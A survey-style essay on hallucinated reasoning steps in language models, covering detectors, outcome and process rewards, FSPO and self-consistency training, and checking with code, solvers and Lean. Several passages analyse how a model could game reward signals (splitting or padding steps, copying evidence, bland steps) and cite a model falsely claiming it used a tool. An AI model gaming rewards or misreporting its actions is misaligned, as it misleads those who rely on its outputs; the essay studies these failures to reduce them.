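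The detector is a weighted sum of the average reasoning score and one measure for each pattern. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, its AUC was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.65 for science and 0.74 for multi-hop questions. GPT-4o, judging from the text alone, scored 0.75, 0.70 and 0.71, so hidden states gave little or no advantage outside mathematics. On a 14-billion-parameter version, the detector scored between 0.73 and 0.76. Sun and colleagues tested it only on these two fairly small models. It needs access to the model's internals, so outside users of closed models can't use it.

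The streaming detector of Lu, Pan and colleagues works while the model is still writing. For each sentence, it averages the hidden states of the tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first. One small classifier uses this average to estimate whether the sentence introduces an error. A second uses both the average and that estimate to estimate whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. The second classifier's score can fall if the model corrects itself, unlike a running count of errors.

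Claude 4.5 labeled more than 200,000 steps from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The AUC for single steps was between 0.87 and 0.93. For the state of the whole trace at its end, the AUC was 0.73 for a Llama model, 0.81 for a Qwen model and 0.92 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

The detector classified 78% of the finished Llama traces correctly, but 73% of the answers in that collection were hallucinated, so flagging every trace would have been almost as accurate. The gain was larger for the DeepSeek model, where about half of the answers were hallucinated and the detector was right 88% of the time.

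Its main weakness is timing. On the Llama model, it caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of a trace, compared with more than 80% in the last third. Catching early errors matters most for a live detector, because more steps can depend on them. The score for the whole trace also stayed high for several steps after a successful correction, so a system that stopped the model at every alarm would interrupt some traces that had already recovered.

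The labels may make the task look easier than it is. They depended partly on whether the final answer was right, and Lu, Pan and colleagues removed traces in which the reasoning recovered implausibly late. The data may therefore contain too few traces that have bad steps but a right answer, which are the hardest to catch by other means.

### When reasoning hides the signs

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), Cheng, Su and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting hides cues that many detectors use. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the detector. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Each cell shows the AUC without the instruction and then with it:

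| Detector | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty over tokens | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.80, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.73, 0.67 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.86, 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.68, 0.87 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.61, 0.75 |

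The detector based on token uncertainty got worse on every set, which fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues. This is likely because the model generates its answer after its reasoning. If the trace already contains the conclusion that the company is in New York, "New York" becomes a near-certain continuation, even if the argument for it was weak. SelfCheckGPT improved on every set, perhaps because each new sample restarts the reasoning and can reach a different conclusion. Step-by-step prompting also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect on the detectors.

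## How training rewards produce or reduce unsupported steps

A detector can flag a bad step only after a model has written it. Training can make a model more or less likely to write bad steps, depending on what the developer rewards.

### What an outcome reward reinforces

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, distinguishes outcome rewards from process rewards by when they arrive. With an outcome reward, every token earns zero except the last, which earns a score for the whole response. With a process reward, the model earns a score at the end of each step.

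An outcome reward doesn't show which parts of a long trace deserve the credit, and one widely used training algorithm makes no attempt to find out. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several traces for the same problem. Trace i gets a reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes every token in the trace more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

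Suppose a model writes four traces for the remainder problem, whose answer is 3. The first is sound. The second swaps the remainders of 1047 and 1050, so two of its steps are false but the product is still right. The third finds all four remainders correctly but makes a mistake in the last multiplication. The fourth gets everything wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the two false remainders in the second trace as strongly as the sound steps in the first. It also discourages the correct remainders in the third.

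Sound traces still earn more reward over many problems, because a trace without a bad step always reaches the right answer, while a trace with one does so with probability g. The average difference is 1 − g. Training therefore strongly favors valid steps when errors nearly always lead to a wrong answer, but the difference is only 0.3 when g is 0.70, as it was for Grok 3 mini on the inequality problems. On a problem so hard that the model never writes a sound trace, the only traces rewarded are those that reach the right answer despite a bad step. This may have happened on the cave-like mazes, where reinforcement learning made correct paths more common but the valid traces behind them rarer.

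### Why guessing pays

An ordinary outcome reward also gives the same score to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of guessing right, the expected scores are:

Guess: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

"I don't know": 0

When training gives a wrong answer the same reward as no answer, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right. A trace that ends in a guess usually contains a step that asserts the answer without support, so rewarding guesses also rewards hallucinated steps.

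Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin their general account of hallucination, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They argue that generating a valid statement is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is valid, and they prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on a matching true-or-false test. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

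Hallucination is still not inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a poor imitation of its training text. Later training could therefore teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how answers are graded. Under any grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, declining is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to produce models that guess.

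Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and the 20% guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

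One reply is that benchmarks are not training rewards, so a developer can penalise wrong answers in training however benchmarks score them. Hu and colleagues describe one such method, TruthRL, which assigns different rewards to correct answers, hallucinations and admissions of uncertainty, and which reduced hallucination on several tasks. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience also shows that a leading developer can produce a model that usually declines to answer when it can't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues would answer that a few special tests can't outweigh all the others, but they offer no direct evidence for this claim about what developers care about.

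Second, the threshold helps only if the model can estimate p accurately. A model that assigns a high probability to an edge that doesn't exist will answer at almost any threshold. The scheme also grades whole responses, so it would not penalize a bad step in a response with a right answer unless a grader applied the penalty to each step.

### Whether training for reasoning raises hallucination

If outcome rewards encourage guessing, models trained on them might hallucinate more than others. Figures from OpenAI drew attention to this possibility in April 2025. The company's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on how the models did in testing, included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

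| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but was also more accurate. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 answered 63 questions in 100 and o3 answered 92, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. That looks more like a greater tendency to answer than a loss of knowledge, and OpenAI also noted that o3 made more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones, which suggests that it had less knowledge. All three are reasoning models and differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the table what reasoning training does.

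The rise has not continued steadily either. GPT-6 Astra gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on the first version of AA-Omniscience, although Claude Opus 5 hallucinated slightly more than its predecessor.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with six reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, on three hallucination benchmarks. The reasoning models hallucinated much more. Li and Ng then read 200 cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They did not examine cases that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so the sample shows how R1 fails but not whether its reasoning does more harm than good.

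The pairs are also poorly matched. In four of the six, the reasoning model was distilled, meaning it learned by imitating R1's traces and not from rewards. DeepSeek built two of those four from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, but the comparison paired them with general-purpose versions. A model specialised in mathematics might well do worse on general knowledge even before learning to reason.

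Li and Ng also offer three theoretical reasons why a reward of 1 or 0 might cause hallucination:

- Learning is erratic when right answers are rare. If the chance of a right answer is p, the standard deviation of a training update is √((1 − p)/p) times its average size. The two are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 the standard deviation is ten times the average.
- The model has to keep trying varied outputs in order to find ones that earn a reward, and varied outputs include more unsupported ones.
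- A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training gives it no push towards a better one.

The first and third reasons explain why training might fail to remove a falsehood, but not why it would add new ones. The second comes closer to explaining that, but a model that needs variety during training does not have to keep it afterwards. Pan and colleagues also list the opposite problem, a collapse in diversity, as a known difficulty of reinforcement learning.

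*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the training recipe matters. Yu and colleagues summarise its comparison of 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions. All four models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning improved on both sets. All three trained with only reinforcement learning got worse on one of the sets, TriviaQA, and most of the models trained with only reinforcement learning or only distillation got worse on both. The recipes also differed in data and rewards, so the order of training may not have caused the difference.

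### Calls to tools that don't exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) provides the best-controlled evidence that reasoning training can do harm. It examines tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or misuses an irrelevant one. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a weather service.

Their test has two tasks, each with 296 requests that the model can't fulfil. In one, the user asks for a specific tool but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to say that the necessary tool is missing. In one failure, Qwen2.5-7B said it had used a tool to look up a restaurant and gave its address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

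The reasoning version did worse in every pair they tested:

| Model pair | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, then its R1-distilled counterpart | 34.8%, 74.3% | 54.7%, 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, then on | 4.1%, 5.4% | 36.2%, 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off, then on | 5.1%, 8.8% | 46.6%, 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 10.8%, 17.6% | 33.8%, 42.6% |
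| Kimi-K2, then Kimi-K2 Thinking | 1.0%, 4.4% | 15.5%, 21.3% |

Some of the differences are small. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B is four more failures out of 296, which could easily be chance. The consistency across model families is stronger evidence than any single row.

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on GSM8K, whose word problems involve no tools. As the model's accuracy in mathematics rose, so did its tool hallucination on both tasks. The increase was therefore not just a habit learned from training data full of tool calls. The researchers attribute it to rewarding confident chains of reasoning, which they say gives a model a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible text.

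In a further experiment, they trained the same starting model on tool-use problems in two ways. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting and the other did not. The data, reward function and training settings were the same:

| Training | Score on tool-use problems | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
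| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100% |

The model that wrote out its reasoning became much worse at detecting when it had no tools, even though it became much better at using them. A general decline in ability doesn't explain this, because its instruction-following scores fell by less than three points and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

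To look for a cause, the researchers measured how much training had changed the model's internal representations. Training on mathematics changed representations of tool requests much more than those of mathematics problems, but training on tool use changed both by similar amounts. Tool hallucination rose in both cases, so uneven change can't be the general explanation.

### Does this meet the survey's test?

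Yu and colleagues' test for a trade-off requires a single change to improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, each by more than a preset margin. The confidence region for the two effects must lie entirely beyond those margins. In a training experiment, both versions must also start from the same base model and differ only in the change being tested. None of the 58 sources they reviewed would have passed this test, even without the requirements on margins and statistical uncertainty.

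The comparison of training with and without written reasoning comes close to meeting this standard, because it changes only one thing and both effects are large. With 296 requests, sampling error on the rise from 41.4% to 90.2% is only about seven points either way, so the rise would exceed almost any reasonable margin. Still, Yin and colleagues set no margins in advance, report no confidence intervals, and don't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

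A more basic obstacle is that tool hallucination and factual unreliability are different problems. A model could call tools that don't exist and still answer factual questions as accurately as before. One problem can also get worse while the other improves. Yu and colleagues cite a comparison in which switching on Qwen3's thinking mode improved factual accuracy overall, though some right answers became wrong. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that the same switch raised tool hallucination.

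So the paper does not pass the test as Yu and colleagues wrote it, but it gives good evidence for the narrower claim that one way of training a model to reason before acting can make it both better at using tools and more likely to invent them.

The damage was hard to undo. Explicitly telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered hallucination on the no-tool task only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues then tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. Hallucination fell to 55.8%, but the tool-use score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that making a model more reliable unavoidably makes it less capable, but results from two remedies don't justify so strong a conclusion. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* describes a different approach, Relign, which lets the model postpone a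 tool call or ask the user for clarification. The paper reports less tool hallucination and better task reliability.

### Process reward models

A developer can also reward the steps themselves, which requires a way to score them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI established this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by training a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. When this model chose among many candidate solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on outcomes.

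A process reward model gives step i a probability rᵢ of being correct. If the label yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, training minimises:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)]

A correct step contributes 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1.

Human labels are expensive, and a single score doesn't show what kind of error a step contains. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, tried to solve both problems. They took correct solutions and had a language model, Llama-3-70B, rewrite chosen steps to contain one of six kinds of error:

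| Error type in FG-PRM | What the step does | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | Contradicts information from the user | Unsupported premise |
| Factual inconsistency | Contradicts a known fact | Unsupported premise |
| Fabrication | States something that neither the context nor outside knowledge can confirm | Unsupported premise |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradicts an earlier step | Usually an invalid inference |
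| Calculation error | Gets a calculation wrong | Invalid inference |
| Instruction inconsistency | Departs from the user's instructions | Depends on the instruction |

They then trained a separate detector for each of the six error types. Each detector estimates the probability that a step is free of its type of error, and a solution's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all steps and detectors. A three-step solution therefore has 18 probabilities. If all of them are 0.99, the score is −0.18. If one drops to 0.2, the score is −1.78.

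Li and colleagues had FG-PRM choose among 64 candidate solutions from Llama-3-70B for each problem. Its choices were correct on 94% of GSM8K problems and 57% of problems in the harder MATH set, compared with 89% and 53% for an ordinary process reward model of the same design. As in Lightman and colleagues' work, these gains come from choosing better among existing solutions, so they don't show how training a model on the scores would affect it. FG-PRM was also worse than ChatGPT and Claude 3 Haiku at detecting factual inconsistencies and fabrications, probably because it is much smaller and stores less factual information.

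A model trained on such scores could exploit them by cramming several operations into one step, because even a correct step lowers the total slightly. A sound ten-step solution with every probability at 0.99 would score −0.60, compared with −0.18 for three steps. Li and colleagues say that length doesn't affect the total because a correct step contributes almost nothing, but these small contributions add up. If the reward instead gave a point for each good step, the model could gain by padding its trace with obvious truths. Yu and colleagues add that rewards can favour a certain style, or favour correcting an error late over avoiding it.

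The risk grows as training goes on. Pan and colleagues explain that a model's output moves further from the text its reward model was trained on, so the reward model ends up scoring unfamiliar traces, and small changes in wording can shift its scores. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it checks formal proofs by fixed rules rather than by patterns learned from examples.

### Checking each sentence against evidence

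Li and Ng's own remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), works on questions that come with evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. A language model gives each sentence of the trace 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a trace with N sentences is:

R = answer reward + (1/N) × sum of the sentence scores

FSPO then calculates advantages as in GRPO and adjusts them sentence by sentence. A contradicted sentence in a trace with a positive advantage gets a negative one, and a supported sentence in a trace with a negative advantage gets a positive one.

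The question about the director of *Casablanca* shows the difference this can make. Suppose the question is which present-day country the director was born in, and a model writes two traces. The first wrongly names Alexander Korda as the director but still reaches the right answer, Hungary. The second correctly names Michael Curtiz but says he was born in Vienna, and so answers Austria. If the evidence covers all four claims, the two traces have total rewards of 1 and 0, and their sentences have these advantages:

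| Sentence | Evidence | Advantage with an outcome reward | Advantage with FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korda directed *Casablanca* | Contradicts it | 1 | −1 |
| Korda was born in what is now Hungary | Supports it | 1 | 1 |
| Curtiz directed *Casablanca* | Supports it | −1 | 1 |
| Curtiz was born in Vienna | Contradicts it | −1 | −1 |

The outcome reward reinforces the false claim about Korda and discourages the true one about Curtiz. FSPO gets all four right. But FSPO's adjustment only changes the sign of an advantage, so if both traces had earned the same total, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

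Li and Ng report that FSPO improved mathematical reasoning and reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. A later test by Hu and colleagues was less favourable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several methods and averaged each method's scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics and hallucination. There was no real difference between FSPO, which averaged 43.85, and plain GRPO, which averaged 43.77. On the hallucination benchmarks, FSPO did better on HaluEval (54.3 against 51.1) but slightly worse on TruthfulQA.

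A model could game FSPO by quoting the evidence. A trace with one supported and one contradicted sentence has an average sentence score of 0. Adding eight sentences copied from the evidence would raise the average to 0.8 without improving the reasoning. Vague sentences also avoid a penalty, since the evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Because the checker compares sentences with evidence, it can miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from true premises.

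### Rewards from the model itself

Sun and colleagues, whose detector measures how much a model's predictions change across its late layers, also used that measure as a training signal, in an algorithm called GRPO-R. They add it through potential-based shaping, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that rewards progress. If Φ(s) is the value given to the reasoning at point s, the bonus for moving to the next point s′ is:

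bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is a discount factor, usually close to 1. If γ is exactly 1, the bonuses over a whole trace sum to the last value minus the first, so the model can't collect more by repeatedly raising and lowering its score. Sun and colleagues report better reasoning and fewer hallucinations. The method's weakness is the score itself. Their detector treats extremely high scores as a warning sign, so a reward that simply favoured higher scores would push the model towards a pattern they associate with errors. Training also changes the layers that produce the score, so a given value may no longer mean what it did at the start.

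Hu and colleagues (July 2026) reward agreement between traces instead. Their method is called step-level self-consistency GRPO, and it uses the group of traces that GRPO already generates:

1. For each step, the model in training judges whether each of the other traces supports it (1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0).
2. The step's consistency score is a weighted sum of these verdicts, with more weight on traces that reached the right answer.
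3. The algorithm compares that score with the average for the steps in the same trace and multiplies the trace's advantage by a weight w.

The formula for the weight is:

w = clip(1 + sign(A) × λ × z, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)

In this formula, z is the number of standard deviations by which the step's score differs from the trace's average, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. "Clip" keeps the result between the two limits. The adjustment reinforces a more consistent step more strongly when the trace's answer is right and penalizes it less when the answer is wrong.

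The method should suit slips that a model makes on one attempt and avoids on another, whatever causes them.

The reported average gain over the baseline is 1.8%. Much of the improvement over plain GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base comes from one mathematics contest, AIME 2025, where the score rose from 26.67% to 43.33%, or from 8 to 13 of 30 problems. On HaluEval, the method scored 52.4, a little above GRPO but below FSPO.

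As with detectors that compare samples, a false belief that appears in every trace goes undetected, and here it even receives a high score. An unusual but correct step can receive a low one. The model could also learn to write bland steps that no other trace would contradict or, because it judges its own steps, to call them consistent more readily. Since the method rewards consistency, consistency could rise during training without any gain in accuracy, though Hu and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the method works. As long as ε is below 1, the weight stays positive, so a false step in a trace with the right answer still gets some reinforcement, whereas FSPO can reverse the sign of the advantage for such a step.

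### Rewards for tree-shaped derivations

All of these methods treat a trace as a sequence of steps, but a derivation may have separate branches. SEER, the system that Chen and colleagues compared with GPT-4, accounts for these branches. During training, a step receives a reward of 1 if it matches a step in the reference derivation, −0.5 if it is redundant (the final conclusion doesn't depend on it), and −1 if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues penalise redundant steps less than wrong ones because a model has to explore to find a good derivation.

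Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit each step with its own reward plus a discounted share of whatever comes next in the text. SEER replaces "next in the text" with "next in the derivation":

Gₜ = rₜ + γ × average of V(s) over the steps that use step t's conclusion

V is the model's estimate of the total reward from a given point on, and γ is 0.95.

Suppose step 1 correctly combines two facts, step 2 wrongly combines two others, and step 3 combines both results and is therefore wrong too. The rewards are 1, −1 and −1. If V is accurate, the two methods give step 1 these returns:

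Sequence: 1 + 0.95 × (−1 + 0.95 × (−1)) = −0.85

Tree: 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = 0.05

The sequence method penalizes step 1 for the error in step 2, although neither depends on the other. If the model had written the steps in the opposite order, the sequence method would have given the correct step 0.05 as well. SEER's method gives each step the same value in either order.

On EntailmentBank, SEER matched the reference tree 5.8 to 9.0 percentage points more often than the best earlier system that used reinforcement learning, depending on the task. Its lead over the best system of any kind was only 1.0 to 1.7 points. On STREET, it improved on earlier results by an average of 4.4 points.

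The reward has the same flaw as STREET's graph accuracy, so a model can get a higher reward by copying the annotators' habits than by giving an equally sound derivation of its own.

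## Checking steps with evidence, code, solvers and proof assistants

Training can make bad steps rarer, but showing that a particular step is sound requires checking it. The most convenient checker is the model that wrote the step.

### When the model checks itself

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with checks by reliable programs, using 100 problems from each of four tasks. The tasks were the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24; graph colouring; Blocksworld, which involves planning how to move blocks into a given arrangement; and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld in disguised wording. GPT-4 tried again whenever the checker rejected its answer, for up to 15 rounds.

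| Problems solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program says only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, program picks a right one | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three tasks, although only the drop in graph colouring is too large to explain by chance. Scores fell because the critic rejected correct solutions. In a separate test with 500 proposed colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. It judged 72.4% of all the colourings correctly, but a critic that rejected every colouring would have scored 76.4%.

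As a critic, GPT-4 often relied on edges that did not exist, typically picking two vertices of the same colour and claiming that an edge connected them. This happened in roughly 70 of its comments on 100 correct colourings. Later reasoning models introduced the same kind of unsupported premise when they tried to solve such problems.

When GPT-4 checked its own plans on Blocksworld, it wrongly rejected only 24 of 155 correct ones, and self-checking helped. So whether self-checking helps depends heavily on how many correct answers the critic wrongly rejects, which is consistent with the correction formula for long chains.

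Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback matters little, because fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well. That fits three of the tasks, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs, including its own. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. GPT-4, which had no special training as a critic, made the opposite mistake with the colourings.

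The training reward, for a response in the required format, was:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons

The model gets a higher reward for reporting that its proof fails than for claiming that a failed proof is sound, but the reward for a sound proof is higher still. Suppose a proof deserves 0. If the model gives it full marks, the self-assessment accuracy and the reward are both 0. If the model reports that the proof fails and correctly explains why, the reward is 0.24. If the proof is sound and the model rates it as sound, the reward is 1.

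The verifier could also hallucinate. At first, its reward depended only on how close its score was to the experts' score, so it could be rewarded for scoring a faulty proof correctly even if it invented the fault. Shao and colleagues added a second check on whether the reported faults existed, and the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The model that performed this check also measured the improvement, so the figure may be too high.

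Human experts' grades of the final proofs are better evidence. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These results show that trained self-checking can work, though repeated checks by one model can still all miss the same error.

### Checking facts against a source

A retrieval-based checker tests a model's response against documents the model did not write. It splits the response into claims, searches for documents about each one, and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. For example, it could reject the claim that Alexander Korda directed *Casablanca* before the model goes on to his birthplace.

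Checking claims one by one can miss an invalid inference. Suppose a model reasons that Michael Curtiz directed *Casablanca*, that Alexander Korda was born in what is now Hungary, and that the director of *Casablanca* was therefore born in what is now Hungary. All three statements are true, so each would pass, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the second premise is about Korda, not Curtiz.

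The source may also be wrong, and the search may miss the right source. About half of the unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined were true, so deleting every unsupported step would remove many true ones. A system could instead mark unsupported claims as unknown, as Yu and colleagues do, and search again or decline to answer.

Claude Opus 4.5's results on HalluHard showed that giving a model a search tool does not ensure that what it writes is checked. The checker also has to judge whether a passage supports a claim. A language model usually makes that judgement, so the check is only partly external.

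### Running the calculation

Running code can show whether an arithmetic step is correct. In the remainder problem, the trace included the step 1024 mod 33 = 29, but the Python expression `1024 % 33` returns 1.

The program checks only the calculation it receives, which may be the wrong one. The faulty STREET solution about the three birds multiplies when it should divide, but the product is correct, so running the multiplication would not reveal the mistake. A program that also tracked units would catch it.

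GPT-4's attempts at the Game of 24 show why the test has to cover every condition. Given the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, it answered 6 / (1 / 4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. The checker Stechly and colleagues used compared the numbers as well as the result, so it rejected the answer.

Some answers are easier to check than others. A program can test a proposed colouring of the eight-vertex graph discussed earlier by checking just 21 edges. But most of the reasoning models' errors on that task were false claims that the graph couldn't be coloured, which leave no colouring to check. A program can still refute such a claim by searching for a valid colouring. With eight vertices and four colours, it has to try at most 4⁸ = 65,536 possibilities, which takes a moment, but the number grows quickly with the size of the graph.

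### Handing the logic to a solver

A solver is a program that looks for values that make every formula in a set true. Logic-LM and SatLM, two systems from 2023, use a language model to translate a word puzzle into formulas and a solver to do the deduction.

A solver can also test a single step. The checker gives it the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all of these, the step is valid. If it finds values that do, they are a counterexample.

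Step 8 of the digit puzzle, which treated statements II and III as sufficient, can serve as an example. Both statements give only the difference between the two digits. The answer is 43, so suppose each statement amounts to saying that the tens digit is one more than the units digit. The check runs as follows:

1. The premises describe two numbers, one with digits t and u and the other with digits t′ and u′, where t − u = 1 and t′ − u′ = 1.
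2. The model's claim is that the two numbers must be the same.
3. The checker adds the opposite, that they differ, and asks the solver for values.
4. The solver can return t = 4, u = 3, t′ = 5 and u′ = 4, which are the numbers 43 and 54.

Both numbers fit the statements, so the statements do not settle the answer, and the checker rejects step 8.

The weak point is the translation. If a language model added an edge between vertices 5 and 7 when it translated the eight-vertex graph, the solver would produce a valid proof that no colouring with four colours exists, but for a different graph. An ordinary program can avoid this risk by writing the formulas itself when the input is a plain list of edges, but not when it is a puzzle in everyday prose.

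A translation can also contain premises that contradict one another. No values satisfy such premises, so every conclusion passes the test. A careful checker therefore first uses the solver to determine whether the premises can all be true together.

### What a proof assistant rejects

A proof assistant is a program for writing statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean is the one that mathematicians and AI companies now use most in this work. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every inference. Lean does not have to find the proof, so it can check proofs far too long for a solver to find.

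Suppose a trace says that a is greater than b and b is greater than c, so a is greater than c. In Lean, this step can be written as:

```
theorem step (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : b > c) : a > c :=
  lt_trans h₂ h₁
```

The first line introduces three real numbers, two premises called h₁ and h₂, and the conclusion. The second line is the proof, which uses `lt_trans`, a library theorem that turns x < y and y < z into x < z. The premises give c < b and b < a, so the theorem produces c < a, which is the same as a > c. Lean accepts the proof.

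Now suppose the model hallucinates the conclusion c > a. The second line still produces c < a, but the statement requires a < c, so Lean reports a mismatch and rejects the step. The statement is false because 3, 2 and 1 satisfy the premises but not the conclusion, and Lean can check that counterexample too. The counterexample is needed because a different proof might succeed where one has failed.

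Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry` or add their own assumptions as axioms. Anyone relying on a formal proof has to confirm that it has no such gaps and uses only the standard axioms. If a proof that Lean accepts meets both conditions, every inference in it is valid.

### Translators that repair mistakes

Lean can check an ordinary trace only after it has been translated into Lean's formal language, usually by a language model. The model might mistranslate the false step "so c > a" as the true statement a > c, and Lean would then accept a step that the trace never contained.

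Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured how often this happens. They took 12,784 steps from ProcessBench solutions without errors and had GPT-5.2 make a small change to each one so that it became false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute every translation. Four results are possible when the prover succeeds:

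| Original step | Prover proves the translation | Prover refutes the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Correct approval | False alarm |
| Invalid | Silent correction, so the error goes unnoticed | Correct rejection |

All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which handled valid steps best, was also the most prone to silent correction on the three harder problem sets. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training translators to produce Lean code that can be proved. A mathematician who wants a theorem may welcome the repair, but it hides the errors that checking a trace is meant to find.

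Some of the repairs are hard to spot. One step relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version gave 51 where the original had 45. The translator Kimina kept the wrong number but declared x to be a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and any conclusion, including the false one, can be proved from it. For the unaltered step, Kimina had correctly made x a real number.

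These rates are lower bounds because the prover sometimes can neither prove nor disprove a translated statement, and the test can't detect a translation that replaces one true statement with an unrelated true one.

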